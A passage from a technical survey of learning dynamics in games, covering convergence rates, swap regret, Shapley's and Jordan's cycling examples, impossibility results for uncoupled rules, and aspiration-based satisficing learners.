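Changing the sign of ε therefore changes this probability by 4δε, so the closer the second player is to equilibrium, the harder it is for the first player to learn. Suppose ε is 0.01. If the second player always plays left, so that δ = 1/2, the difference is 0.02, and random variation shrinks to that size after about 600 plays of top. If the second player is already close to equilibrium, with δ = 0.01, the difference is 0.0004 and this takes about 1.6 million plays.

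Detecting a difference of size δε takes on the order of 1/(δε)² rounds. If both players must keep the gap below some small g in every round, δ can be at most of order g, and the first player must also detect values of ε of order g. That takes about 1/g⁴ rounds, so after T rounds the gap can't reliably be smaller than order T^(−1/4).

The average gap can shrink somewhat faster, because players can accept a few bad rounds to learn. If they explore boldly in a fraction g of the rounds, detecting ε takes about 1/g³ rounds, which gives a bound of T^(−1/3). These bounds describe how learning slows down, and their constants are small. The constant in the T^(−1/4) bound is 1/236, so after 100 million rounds the theorem rules out only guarantees of a gap below about 0.00004.

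Fiegel and colleagues also give two methods that nearly match the bounds. In the first, the players explore in the same rounds and otherwise play their best current estimates, exploring less often over time. They need a shared random number to fix the schedule. The second uses a strong penalty, but setting its strength requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. A follow-up, *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026), aims to remove both limitations with a penalty that grows without bound as any action's probability approaches zero, which keeps every action in use.

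A player who also sees the opponent's action can learn much more easily, because it can estimate each cell of the payoff matrix separately. Even so, the players can't simply stop using pairs of actions that look bad. Hait and colleagues describe a game where each player has three actions, and both choosing their third is an equilibrium only if an unknown number ε is zero. To estimate ε, one player has to choose its second action while the other chooses its third, and each such pair has a gap above 1.

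Their method, which also uses the log-barrier penalty, achieves a rate of t^(−1/2) with high probability. The players divide the rounds into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each block, they estimate the payoffs from what they have seen, solve the estimated game with the penalty included, and play that solution until the block ends. They change their strategies only about 20 times in a million rounds.

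| What each player observes | Best rate for the current strategies | Rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| What every action would have earned | 1/t | 2 times as many |
| Its own payoff and the opponent's action | t^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Only its own payoff, average gap | t^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Only its own payoff, high probability | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the number of actions. Some full-feedback rules converge at geometric rates, which are eventually faster than 1/t but depend on the game.

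Zhang and Stella note that the guarantees for optimistic rules usually assume accurate feedback, and that these rules perform worse when the feedback is noisy or biased.

### Players who are copies of each other

All these results depend on both players using a particular rule. In *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play*, Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider (2024) ask whether some general property of a rule could be enough to make play settle. They consider swap regret, a stricter version of ordinary regret. It compares a player's total with what the player would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another (for example, playing paper whenever it had played rock), rather than by playing one fixed action throughout.

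Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both cycle through rock, paper and scissors in step. Every round is a tie, and any fixed action would also have broken even, so ordinary regret is zero. But either player would have won every round by playing paper in place of rock, scissors in place of paper and rock in place of scissors, so swap regret is positive.

The theorem covers symmetric zero-sum games, in which the players could swap roles without changing the game. If both players use the same no-swap-regret rule and start the same way, then in almost all such games the share of rounds they spend close to equilibrium approaches 100% as play continues. The proof has three steps.

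1. If neither player has swap regret, the frequencies of their joint actions approach a correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern from which neither could gain by swapping actions. Almost every symmetric zero-sum game has only one, and it consists of both players independently using the same equilibrium strategy y.
2. The players start alike and use the same rule, so they have the same strategy x(t) in every round. The probability that both choose action a in round t is therefore x_a(t)², and its average over the rounds approaches y_a².
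3. The average of x_a(t) also approaches y_a. A quantity whose average is y_a and whose average square is y_a² has no variance, so x_a(t) must be close to y_a in nearly every round.

This is weaker than last-iterate convergence, because the players may keep leaving the equilibrium forever, though only rarely. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* therefore slightly overstates the result by calling it convergence to Nash equilibrium.

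The guarantee can fail in games that are not symmetric, such as matching pennies, where one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. When the players take turns best-responding, their four-round cycle has no swap regret. Whichever side the first player shows, the second shows heads half the time and tails half the time, so neither could have gained by swapping actions. The gap is still 2 in every round. Paes Leme and colleagues show that the guarantee can also fail in symmetric games if the players start differently.

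To guarantee low swap regret, a learning rule must also make the player's choice depend on when each payoff arrived. The running scores in follow-the-regularized-leader are the same whatever order the payoffs arrive in, and Paes Leme and colleagues prove that no rule based only on such scores can guarantee low swap regret.

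## Is there a learning rule that settles in every game?

In zero-sum games, Robinson's theorem shows that the averages of fictitious play converge to equilibrium, and optimistic or forgetful players can bring their current strategies to equilibrium or close to it. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports that Lloyd Shapley's 1964 counterexample overturned many game theorists' belief that learning would justify Nash equilibrium in every game.

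### Shapley's game

Shapley defined his game by inequalities between payoffs. In a version with simple numbers, both players choose rock, paper or scissors. The first player earns 1 if the two actions match, and the second earns 1 if its action beats the first's. All other payoffs are 0. Each cell below gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

| First player / second player | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
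|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Paper | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Scissors | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The payoffs add up to 1 in six cells and to 0 in the other three, so the game is not zero-sum. In its only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time and earn 1/3 on average. Suppose both players use fictitious play, start with rock, and keep their current action whenever it ties for best.

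| Rounds | First player | Second player | Length of run | Who earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 1 | First |
| 2–3 | Rock | Paper | 2 | Second |
| 4–7 | Paper | Paper | 4 | First |
| 8–14 | Paper | Scissors | 7 | Second |
| 15–26 | Scissors | Scissors | 12 | First |
| 27–45 | Scissors | Rock | 19 | Second |
| 46–74 | Rock | Rock | 29 | First |
| 75–118 | Rock | Paper | 44 | Second |
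| 119–184 | Paper | Paper | 66 | First |

The players cycle through the same six cells forever. Each run eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before (the exact ratio solves λ³ = λ² + 1). Runs also get longer in matching pennies, but there each one becomes a negligible share of all play so far. In Shapley's game, the run that has just ended always makes up about 32 per cent of all play so far, so the averages never stop moving. The share of rounds in which the first player has chosen rock keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 per cent.

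Failing to settle does not hurt the players here. They never reach the three cells where both get zero, and each player's long-run average payoff stays between 0.41 and 0.59, above the 1/3 it would earn at equilibrium.

### Which cycles last

James Jordan's 1993 game has three players but only two actions. Each player shows a coin and earns 1 if it differs from the next player's, with the third player comparing its coin to the first's. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Suppose they show heads, tails, heads. The third player matches the first, so it switches to tails. The second now matches the third, so it switches to heads. That makes the first match the second, so it switches to tails. After six such switches the coins are back where they started, and fictitious play again approaches this cycle instead of the equilibrium.

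Biggar and Papadimitriou find such cycles using a preference graph, which has a point for every combination of single actions and an arrow wherever one player would gain by switching actions. In both games the graph contains a loop of six arrows that no arrow leaves. They prove that players who come near such a loop stay near it, both in a continuous version of fictitious play and under the replicator dynamics. The result depends only on the direction of the arrows, so small changes to the payoffs don't affect it.

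Other loops have exits and can still be stable. For these, Biggar and Papadimitriou give a polynomial-time test based on the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how one lap changes the players' accumulated payoffs. A loop stable under one of the two dynamics is also stable under the other.

Matching pennies also has a loop, but with only four arrows. If fictitious play follows a stable four-arrow loop, the averages still converge to an equilibrium. Krishna and Sjöström proved that in a two-player game with an interior equilibrium, the averages cannot converge if play follows a longer loop. Shapley's game is the smallest two-player game in which a loop of more than four arrows has no exit.

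### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that no rule in a very large class settles at a Nash equilibrium in every game. These rules are uncoupled, meaning that each player adjusts using everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not anyone else's payoffs. Fictitious play and the replicator dynamics are both uncoupled. The result doesn't assume that players try to earn more, so it also covers rules that a player would have no reason to use.

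Their proof slightly varies the payoffs in Jordan's game. Each player earns an amount *a*, which can differ between players, for showing heads against tails, and 1 for showing tails against heads. In Jordan's game, *a* = 1 for everyone. The third player wants to differ from the first, so the first player's equilibrium odds must make the third indifferent between heads and tails. Those odds therefore depend on the third player's *a*.

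1. Suppose that an uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in all these games. Put the first player at 51 per cent heads and the other two at even odds.
2. If the third player's a were 1.041, this would be the equilibrium, and the first player would have to stay where it is.
3. The first player's own payoffs are the same in that game as in Jordan's, and its rule doesn't use the third player's payoffs. So it must stay at 51 per cent in Jordan's game too.
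4. The same holds for every player. When one of them strays from even odds and the others don't, nothing pulls it back.
5. Near the equilibrium, a matrix describes how each player's displacement affects everyone's motion. Step 4 makes its diagonal zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. An equilibrium that attracts from all directions needs eigenvalues with negative real parts, and these can't add up to zero.

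Step 4 does not apply to forgetful players in matching pennies, because forgetting always pulls them towards even odds, which is the equilibrium of that game. In games with a different equilibrium, the same pull makes them settle in the wrong place.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that use only the current state. It requires the pull towards equilibrium to appear in the linear approximation, and the rule to work across a whole family of games. In a zero-sum game, a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the opponent's, so step 2 no longer works, because changing one player's payoffs also changes the other's. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do reach the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game.

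Uncoupled rules can also reach a weaker target in every game. If no player has swap regret, the frequencies of joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains. In Shapley's game, one correlated equilibrium puts probability 1/6 on each of the six cells in the cycle. A first player told to play rock knows that the second is playing rock or paper with equal probability, so it can't gain by disobeying, and the same reasoning applies to the second player. Each earns 1/2 on average, more than at the Nash equilibrium. Ordinary no-regret rules guarantee only that play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which in some games can consist entirely of actions that always earn less than some other action.

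### Mixed equilibria and regularized learning

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, prove that in almost all games, with any number of players, only strict equilibria attract all nearby starting points under follow-the-regularized-leader. At a strict equilibrium each player has exactly one best response, so nobody mixes.

For interior equilibria, in which players mix among all their actions, the proof uses volume preservation, the property behind the recurrence theorem. This property holds in every game, not only zero-sum ones. Equilibria in which players mix among only some of their actions need a longer argument, because strategies near the edges of the strategy space can converge without any loss of volume.

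Play can still settle at a mixed equilibrium, as it does for gradual learners in Moon's enlarged matching pennies. But which equilibrium they reach depends on where they start, so no single equilibrium attracts play from every nearby starting point. The theorem also doesn't cover optimistic or forgetful players, since they don't use plain follow-the-regularized-leader.

### Rational players who cannot predict each other

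Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider more sophisticated learners, who forecast the opponent's next move by any method they like and then choose a strategy that is exactly optimal given the forecast. The game is close to matching pennies, but the prizes are treats such as ice cream and milkshakes instead of dollars, and neither player knows how much the other enjoys each treat. Formally, every payoff includes a small random amount, drawn once before the first round, and each player sees only its own payoffs.

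If players care only about the current round, the second player will mix only when its forecast gives heads and tails exactly equal expected payoffs. This might require a forecast that the first player will show heads with probability exactly 0.5037. Forecasts can depend only on past moves, and after ten rounds there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories, so a forecasting method can produce at most that many forecasts. The required probability comes from a continuous distribution, so the chance that any of these forecasts equals it is zero. The same argument applies to the first player, so both players choose a single action with certainty. If both had forecast well, these two actions would be best responses to each other. Matching pennies has no such pair, so at least one player must forecast badly.

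Far-sighted players are harder to analyse because they might accept a loss now to influence later play. Foster and Young prove that if both players forecast well, then after some history both would have to randomize for many rounds in a row. Otherwise one would be nearly certain to show a particular side, and the other could win easily. Again, the probability of staying indifferent for that long is zero. So at least one player never learns to predict the other, and their strategies don't come close to equilibrium, however patient they are and whatever they believed at the start.

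An older result by Kalai and Lehrer seems to contradict this. Rational players do learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some positive probability to the strategy the opponent is using. Foster and Young's example shows how hard this condition is to meet. Suppose each player believes that the other chooses actions by tossing a coin of unknown bias. Each will then almost always have a single best action, so neither will randomize as the other expects.

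The proof requires players to be uncertain about payoffs and to optimize exactly. If both players know that the prize is a dollar, they can play each action with equal probability. A player willing to mix between two almost equally good actions would not need an exact tie. The theorem concerns what the players can predict, and an outside observer may still see their average strategies approach equilibrium.

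### Equilibria that form a loop

All three arguments apply only when there are limits on what the players know or how they adjust. In 2023, Milionis and colleagues dropped such limits and asked whether any continuous rule could lead to exactly the equilibria of a game. They found a game with three actions per player for which no continuous rule can. Its equilibria form a closed loop in the space of strategies.

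The argument is topological. A continuous rule can't move every point of a disk onto its rim while leaving each rim point in place, because that would require tearing the disk. Like the disk, the space of strategies has no holes, and the loop of equilibria corresponds to the rim.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this leaves much open. The game is degenerate, meaning that numerical coincidences give some strategies more best responses than usual, and almost all games are nondegenerate. The theorem also requires a strong kind of convergence, in which every equilibrium is a resting point and a single measure of progress treats all connected equilibria alike. Without that requirement, the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium and moving straight toward it works from every starting point.

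A learning rule that heads straight for an equilibrium must first compute the direction, which can be hard. Biggar and colleagues show that, given the direction, a polynomial-time procedure can find the equilibrium on that line. Computing even one step is therefore as hard as computing an equilibrium. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can do this for general two-player games. (The problem is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find.) In a zero-sum game, however, a linear program finds an equilibrium efficiently, so a player who knows the payoffs can compute the step.

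Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that converges in all games has some step that is hard to compute, unless all PPAD problems are easy. This is stronger than claiming that learning must be slow, because a slow rule might take exponentially many easy steps, and the known hardness results don't exclude that. They also give a reason why the usual style of proof, which treats the rule as a black box, probably can't settle the conjecture.

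A loop of equilibria can also block convergence in zero-sum games whose payoffs are not linear in each player's strategy. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoff is quadratic. The game's local equilibria, where neither player can gain to first order by a small change, form a loop of six line segments plus one separate point. No continuous deterministic learning rule can leave every local equilibrium fixed and also attract all starting points to the whole set in a stable way. This result covers extragradient and optimistic steps and methods with a finite memory, as long as the memory returns to a fixed state at every equilibrium.

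The barrier remains under small changes to the quadratic payoffs, so it doesn't depend on their exact values. It doesn't apply to rules that are random, that jump, or that aim for one particular local equilibrium. In zero-sum games given by a payoff matrix, the set of equilibria is convex, so it has no hole and the barrier never arises.

### Random search

Players who may experiment at random can do much better. Suppose that everyone remembers the last two rounds and follows the rule that Hart and Mas-Colell gave in 2006:

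- if all players repeated their actions in the last two rounds, and a player's own action is a best response to the others', it plays that action again;
- otherwise it picks an action at random.

Each player checks only its own payoffs, so the rule is uncoupled. Play stops changing only when every player is best-responding at the same time. If the game has an equilibrium in which each player uses a single action, the players eventually play it twice in a row by chance and then stay there. With two players, 50 actions each and one such equilibrium, this takes on the order of six million (2,500²) rounds.

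For mixed equilibria, the players search for a block of K rounds instead of a single pair of actions. They stop searching once they have repeated a block in which their action frequencies are approximately best responses to each other. Each player then draws its actions at random with those frequencies in every later round. In matching pennies, a block of two rounds is enough if each player shows heads once and tails once. Once they have repeated such a block, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability from then on.

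This works in every game with bounded payoffs, to any chosen accuracy short of perfection. But the players must be able to keep the block they found in memory. Remembering only the last R rounds is not enough, however large R is, because any sequence of R rounds can occur by chance, and a player who has the same payoffs in two games must behave the same way after that sequence in both, even if the games have different equilibria.

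The waiting times are impractically long. For two-by-two games with payoffs between −1 and 1, Hart and Mas-Colell's sufficient condition gives blocks of 400 rounds if neither player is to be able to gain more than 0.02 by deviating. The chance that random play repeats such a block exactly is 4^(−400), or about 1 in 10²⁴¹.

Players must also be free to experiment with any action. The guarantee is lost even if the only restriction is that they avoid whichever action is currently worst. In Jordan's game each player has two actions, so avoiding the worse one means always choosing the better one, which leads back to the cycle of six.

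### What happens in typical games

An impossibility theorem needs only one game in which learning fails to settle. To study games that nobody had designed, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, drew payoffs at random for two players with 50 actions each and simulated multiplicative weights with memory loss. They varied the correlation between the players' payoffs, from −1 in a zero-sum game to 0 when the payoffs are unrelated, and the rate α at which players forget.

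| Correlation of payoffs | Memory | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Near −1 | Short | Strategies come to rest |
| About −0.6 | Long | Chaos with the most dimensions |
| Near 0 | Long | Cycles or chaos |

In the chaotic cases, an action's probability can be high for a short time and then fall as low as 10^(−72). The players' payoffs also fluctuate in bursts, much as prices do in financial markets. For very large games, Galla and Farmer calculated that the boundary between settling and not settling depends only on the correlation and on the ratio of α to the step size.

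Games close to zero-sum are therefore easier to learn, but only for players who forget, and those players generally settle some way from equilibrium. Galla and Farmer also conjecture that in some games every learning algorithm must end in high-dimensional chaos. Taken literally, that can't be right, because the random search with a finite memory settles near an equilibrium in every game. The conjecture is more plausible for rules that respond to payoffs and have a realistic amount of time.

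Results for typical games are more encouraging. A game is generic if each player always has exactly one best response to any combination of single actions by the others. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that in generic two-player games with an equilibrium in single actions, the players reach one if each repeats its last action when that was a best response to the other's, and otherwise picks at random. With more players, no such rule works in every generic game. But Johnston, Savery, Scott and Tarbush showed in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) that simple uncoupled rules reach an equilibrium in single actions in all but a small fraction of the generic games that have one.

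How reassuring this is depends on how many games have a pure equilibrium. If all payoffs are independent random numbers, each cell of an n-by-n game is an equilibrium with probability 1/n², so there is one per game on average. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium cell must hold both the highest number in its column and the lowest in its row. The probability that a game has such a cell is n!n!/(2n − 1)!, which shrinks very fast as n grows.

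| Actions per player | Unrelated payoffs: games with an equilibrium in single actions | Zero-sum: games with an equilibrium in single actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 67% |
| 3 | 79% | 30% |
| 10 | 67% | 1 in 9,200 |
| 50 | 64% | 1 in 10²⁷ |

In zero-sum games, the opponent's best reply to an action is the one that hurts the player most, so pairs of actions that are best replies to each other are rare. Matching pennies has no such pair, and the rule for generic games keeps its players moving forever. After each round, the winner repeats its choice because it was already best-responding, while the loser picks again at random. Half the time the loser switches. It then wins the next round, and the other player becomes the one who may switch. The coins follow the same four-step cycle as when the players took turns best-responding, but at irregular intervals.

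## What if the equilibrium is reached and one player still wants more?

Researchers use "satisfied" in two senses, and a player can be satisfied in one but not the other. So a player who wins a round of matching pennies may not be satisfied in both senses, even though it made the best available reply to the other player's coin.

In *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* by Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024), a player is satisfied when its strategy is a best response, meaning it can't gain by switching while the other players keep their strategies. By definition, every player at a Nash equilibrium is satisfied in this sense. Satisfaction can also mean that a player's payoff meets its aspiration level. Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, trace this idea to Herbert Simon, who coined the word "satisficing" for accepting what is good enough. A satisficing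 player searches until it finds an option whose payoff is at least its aspiration level. No equilibrium can guarantee that payoff, because the player may aspire to more than the game can give.

### Two aspirations and one payoff

Suppose that the first player aspires to a and the second to b. If the first player's expected payoff is u, the second player's is −u. Both are satisfied when a ≤ u and b ≤ −u, or in one line

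a ≤ u ≤ −b.

No such u exists unless a + b ≤ 0. If a + b is positive, every pair of strategies leaves at least one player dissatisfied, equilibria included. The two shortfalls always add up to at least a + b, so changing strategies can at best pass the shortfall from one player to the other. Taking turns at winning doesn't help either, because the players' long-run average payoffs also add up to zero. (In Shapley's game, which isn't zero-sum, both players could earn more by cycling than they would at equilibrium.)

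An equilibrium satisfies both players only if the first player's aspiration a is at most the game's value v and the second player's aspiration b is at most −v. Each player can guarantee such an aspiration by playing an equilibrium strategy. A player that wants more can get it only if the opponent plays badly.

In the enlarged matching pennies of value 1/4, where the second player can also play safe, a second player who aspires to 0 gets −1/4 in every equilibrium. Suppose the first player shows heads or tails with equal probability in every round. The second player repeats its action if its last payoff met its aspiration, and otherwise picks one of its three actions at random. Safe always gives it −1/4, while heads and tails each give it either −1 or 0, an average of −1/2.

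| Second player's aspiration | Rounds that leave it dissatisfied | Rounds in which it plays safe | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 100% | 33% | −0.42 |
| 0 | 60% | 20% | −0.45 |
| −1/4 | none in the end | all in the end | −0.25 |
| −1 | none | all or none | −0.25 or −0.50 |

For the second row, let q be the share of rounds in which the player plays safe. Safe always leaves the player dissatisfied and a coin does so half the time, so the player is dissatisfied in a share (1 + q)/2 of rounds. After each of those rounds it draws safe one time in three, so q = (1 + q)/6, which gives q = 1/5.

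Aspiring to 0 instead of −1/4 therefore lowers this player's payoff by 0.20 a round. An aspiration above 0 lowers it slightly less, because the player no longer repeats a coin just because it was lucky. In the last row, the player accepts anything, so it keeps whichever action it picked first, and two times out of three it loses twice as much with that action as it would with safe.

Modest aspirations can thus let players settle away from equilibrium. If both players of this game aspire to 0, they are both satisfied only if they always show different sides, and the first player then passes up a payoff of 1 in every round. Even aspirations that exactly match the equilibrium payoffs don't guarantee that players settle at an equilibrium. In ordinary matching pennies, the expected payoff is 0 whenever either player uses even odds. If the first player always shows heads and the second uses even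 odds, both get the 0 they aspire to, but the gap is 1 because the second player could win every round by always showing tails.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

The simplest aspiration-based rule is win-stay, lose-shift, which experimenters also look for in people and animals. A player repeats its last action if the payoff met its aspiration and switches if it didn't. In matching pennies, exactly one player loses each round, and that player switches.

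| Round | First player | Second player | Who loses and switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Second |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | First |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | Second |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | First |

Round 5 is the same as round 1, so the cycle repeats forever, with the urge to act alternating between the players. Players follow the same cycle when they take turns to best-respond, and it has the same long-run frequencies as fair coin-tossing and a gap of 2 in every round. But here neither player has to see the other's coin or even know that it has an opponent.

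Any aspiration above −1 and up to 1 produces this cycle, because a win meets it and a loss doesn't. Aspirations outside that range produce different results. In the next table, the second player aspires to 0, and each result holds from round 2 at the latest.

| First player's aspiration | What the first player does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or lower | Never switches | Second player wins every round |
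| Above −1, up to 1 | Switches after each loss | Each wins half the rounds |
| Above 1 | Switches every round | First player wins every round |

The player who is never satisfied does best, but only by luck. Once the coins match, the second player switches because it lost and the first switches because it always does, so the coins match again and the first player keeps winning. An opponent who noticed that the first player alternates could win every round.

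In rock-paper-scissors, a tiny difference in aspiration can determine whether the players settle, because a tie scores 0. Suppose a dissatisfied player picks one of the three actions at random. If both players aspire to exactly 0, a tie satisfies them both. They reach a tie after about three rounds on average and then repeat it forever, even if it is rock against rock and either could win by switching to paper. If both aspire to slightly more than 0, every round leaves at least one player dissatisfied, so they never settle.

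More patient players still cycle, only more slowly. Patokos (2014), in *Introducing Disappointment Dynamics and Comparing Behaviors in Evolutionary Games*, simulates populations of 1,000 agents who switch actions when they are disappointed, meaning that another action would have given a higher payoff against the opponent's actual move. In two-player matching pennies, the loser would switch with probability 1/3 under his least patient rule. Under his two more patient rules, the loser would switch after three losses in a row, which stretches the four-round cycle to twelve rounds. Patokos finds that players who wait for disappointment to build up generally get better outcomes in antagonistic games. Waiting may help them avoid harmful conflict in his symmetric games, but matching pennies has no joint loss to avoid.

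*Competing neural networks* applies the same idea to a player's method of choosing. In its version of matching pennies, two simple neural networks play each other, and the winner of a round can leave its connection weights unchanged because they just produced a win.

### When bad luck counts as failure

At the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player's expected payoff is 0, but every round ends in a win or a loss. A player who aspires to 0 is satisfied at equilibrium if it judges by its expected payoff. If it judges by its realised payoff instead, it is dissatisfied after every loss, or about half the time. Bad luck then prompts it to change strategy, even though its expected payoff would be 0 whatever it did.

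Averaging payoffs over many rounds seems an obvious remedy. Suppose both players keep tossing fair coins, and each compares their average payoff over a window of rounds with their aspiration. The table gives the probability that at least one player is dissatisfied after a window.

| Rounds in the window | Both aspire to 0 | Both aspire to −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 23% |
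| 100 | 92% | 3.5% |
| 400 | 96% | 0.005% |

Longer windows don't help players who aspire to exactly the value of the game. One player's average is always the negative of the other's, so someone falls short unless the window ends in an exact tie, and exact ties become rarer in longer windows. Averaging works only if the players accept slightly less than the value. If they accept up to 0.2 less, they are almost never disappointed with a window of 400 rounds.

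Even without luck, play may never settle if players keep raising their aspirations. *Stubborn Learning* (Laslier and Walliser, 2011) studies players who each set a number between 0 and 1, such as x or y in matching pennies, and observe their exact payoffs. After each small step, a player continues in the same direction if its payoff rose and turns back if its payoff fell. In effect, it aspires to do better than last time. In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs move in opposite directions, so away from the edges exactly one of them turns back after each step.

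One player therefore moves steadily while the other steps back and forth. In matching pennies, the player closer to even odds moves steadily. It passes even odds and continues until it is farther from them than the other player, and then the two swap roles. Laslier and Walliser show that the players' strategies trace a slowly expanding square around the equilibrium until they reach an edge of the strategy space, then cycle around its edges.

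### Aspirations that adapt

A fixed aspiration may be impossible to meet, so most models let experience change it. Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) study two players who each have two actions. A player switches only if its payoff falls below its aspiration, with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. Aspirations follow the payoffs received, with occasional small random shocks. Their games include the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. If aspirations adapt slowly and shocks are rare, both players end up cooperating most of the time, even though mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

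Stimpson and Goodrich extend this to a dilemma with any number of players. Each player divides some units between itself and the group. Everyone earns 1 if they all give everything and 0 if they all give nothing, and giving nothing is the only equilibrium. A dissatisfied player picks a new action at random, and after each round

new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × latest payoff,

where λ is between 0 and 1, and a higher λ means slower change. In their example with two players, λ is 0.99 and the aspirations start at 1.5 and 2, which is more than the players could both earn. Both players keep searching while their aspirations fall. When they reach 1, full cooperation becomes good enough for both, and if the players hit on it they stay there.

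This works because some outcome pays both players well. In a zero-sum game none does, and the formula shows what happens instead. If both players use the same λ, adding their two updates cancels the payoffs:

new total aspiration = λ × old total aspiration.

The total shrinks towards zero but never changes sign. If it starts at 3.5, as above, it is still about 0.00015 after 1,000 rounds. Since both players can be satisfied only when a + b ≤ 0, the high initial aspirations that lead to cooperation in the social dilemma leave at least one player dissatisfied in every round of a zero-sum game. If the total starts below zero, both players may be satisfied with the same pair of actions, and they then repeat it forever whether or not it is an equilibrium. In matching pennies, this can't happen if both aspirations start above −1, because they stay above −1 and the loser's payoff of −1 always falls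 short.

The same formula implies that a player's average payoff equals its average aspiration in the long run, since any lasting difference would keep pushing the aspiration up or down. Even so, the player may be dissatisfied in half the rounds.

### Talking a player out of its equilibrium

Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, show how an opponent can exploit this rule. In their first zero-sum example, the first player receives:

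| First player / second player | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −9 |
| B | 3 | 2 |

The only equilibrium is B and b, so the value is 2. Suppose the first player follows the adaptive rule and the second can see the first player's aspiration and next action.

1. Once the first player's aspiration is below 2, it is satisfied with B and keeps playing it.
2. The second player then plays a for a while. The first player gets 3 each time, and its aspiration rises above 2.
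3. The second player returns to b. The pair is now exactly the equilibrium, but the first player gets 2 and wants more.
4. The first player starts picking at random. Whenever it picks A, the second player makes sure that it gets −9.
5. These losses pull its aspiration back below 2, and the process starts again.

In step 3, the first player is best-responding and receiving the value of the game, so it can't gain by changing its strategy alone. It leaves the equilibrium only because it received a payoff of 3 in the preceding rounds.

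Crandall and Goodrich call this pumping. The damage is limited, because the player's average payoff has to match its average aspiration. When the aspiration is near 2, one payoff of −9 lowers it by about 0.11 if λ is 0.99 and by about 0.011 if λ is 0.999. In their simulations, the average payoff approaches 2 as the aspiration adapts more slowly.

A second example adds a third action and changes the payoffs:

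| First player / second player | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1.8 | 1 |

C is worse than B against either reply, and the value of the game is 15/7, or about 2.14. If pumping lowers the first player's aspiration to 1.8 while it plays C against a, it becomes satisfied with C. The second player, having exploited the first player's dissatisfaction, can then exploit its satisfaction just by continuing to play a.

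The opponent can exploit the satisficing player without seeing everything. Crandall and Goodrich also tested an ordinary learning rule, WoLF-PHC, which adjusts faster when it is losing. It learned to exploit the satisficing player when λ was 0.99, but when λ was 0.999 the satisficing player averaged more than 2. WoLF-PHC might have done better with different settings.

Their remedy is to disturb the aspiration occasionally, in a way that the player learns from experience. They prove that the resulting rule, SALT, earns nearly as much as the best payoff a player can guarantee with a single action, in every matrix game and against any opponent. In the second example that payoff is 2, slightly below the game's value. In matching pennies it is −1, the worst possible payoff, so any rule would meet the guarantee.

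### Which aspiration results cover zero-sum games?

*Satisfaction Equilibrium* (Ross and Chaib-draa, 2006) defines a satisfaction equilibrium as an outcome that satisfies every player. Players who know only their own payoffs can't work out a Nash equilibrium, but each can tell whether it is satisfied. *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks* (2011) applies the idea to radio devices, each of which only needs to observe whether it is satisfied. In that paper, learning is finished when every device is satisfied and none changes its action again.

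A zero-sum game has a satisfaction equilibrium exactly when the players can reach a payoff u with a ≤ u ≤ −b. If the players must use single actions, u must also be an entry in the payoff matrix, which is a strong restriction. For example, two players of matching pennies who would each accept an average loss of 0.9 a round have no satisfaction equilibrium in single actions, because the loser of a round gets −1.

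In Ross and Chaib-draa's experiments, players generally coordinated on a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where no player can gain unless another loses. Every outcome of a zero-sum game is Pareto-optimal, so this finding doesn't help predict which one the players will reach.

Young proposed a rule called interactive trial-and-error learning. Each player remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, and its payoffs change its "mood", which is only a label for the part of the rule that applies. Slides from Brookings (2016) list four moods: content, hopeful, watchful and discontent.

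- A content player repeats its benchmark action, occasionally experiments, and adopts an experiment that pays more.
- If its payoff changes although it did not experiment, it becomes hopeful or watchful and waits to see whether the change lasts.
- If a drop lasts, it becomes discontent and tries actions at random until it accepts one as its new benchmark.

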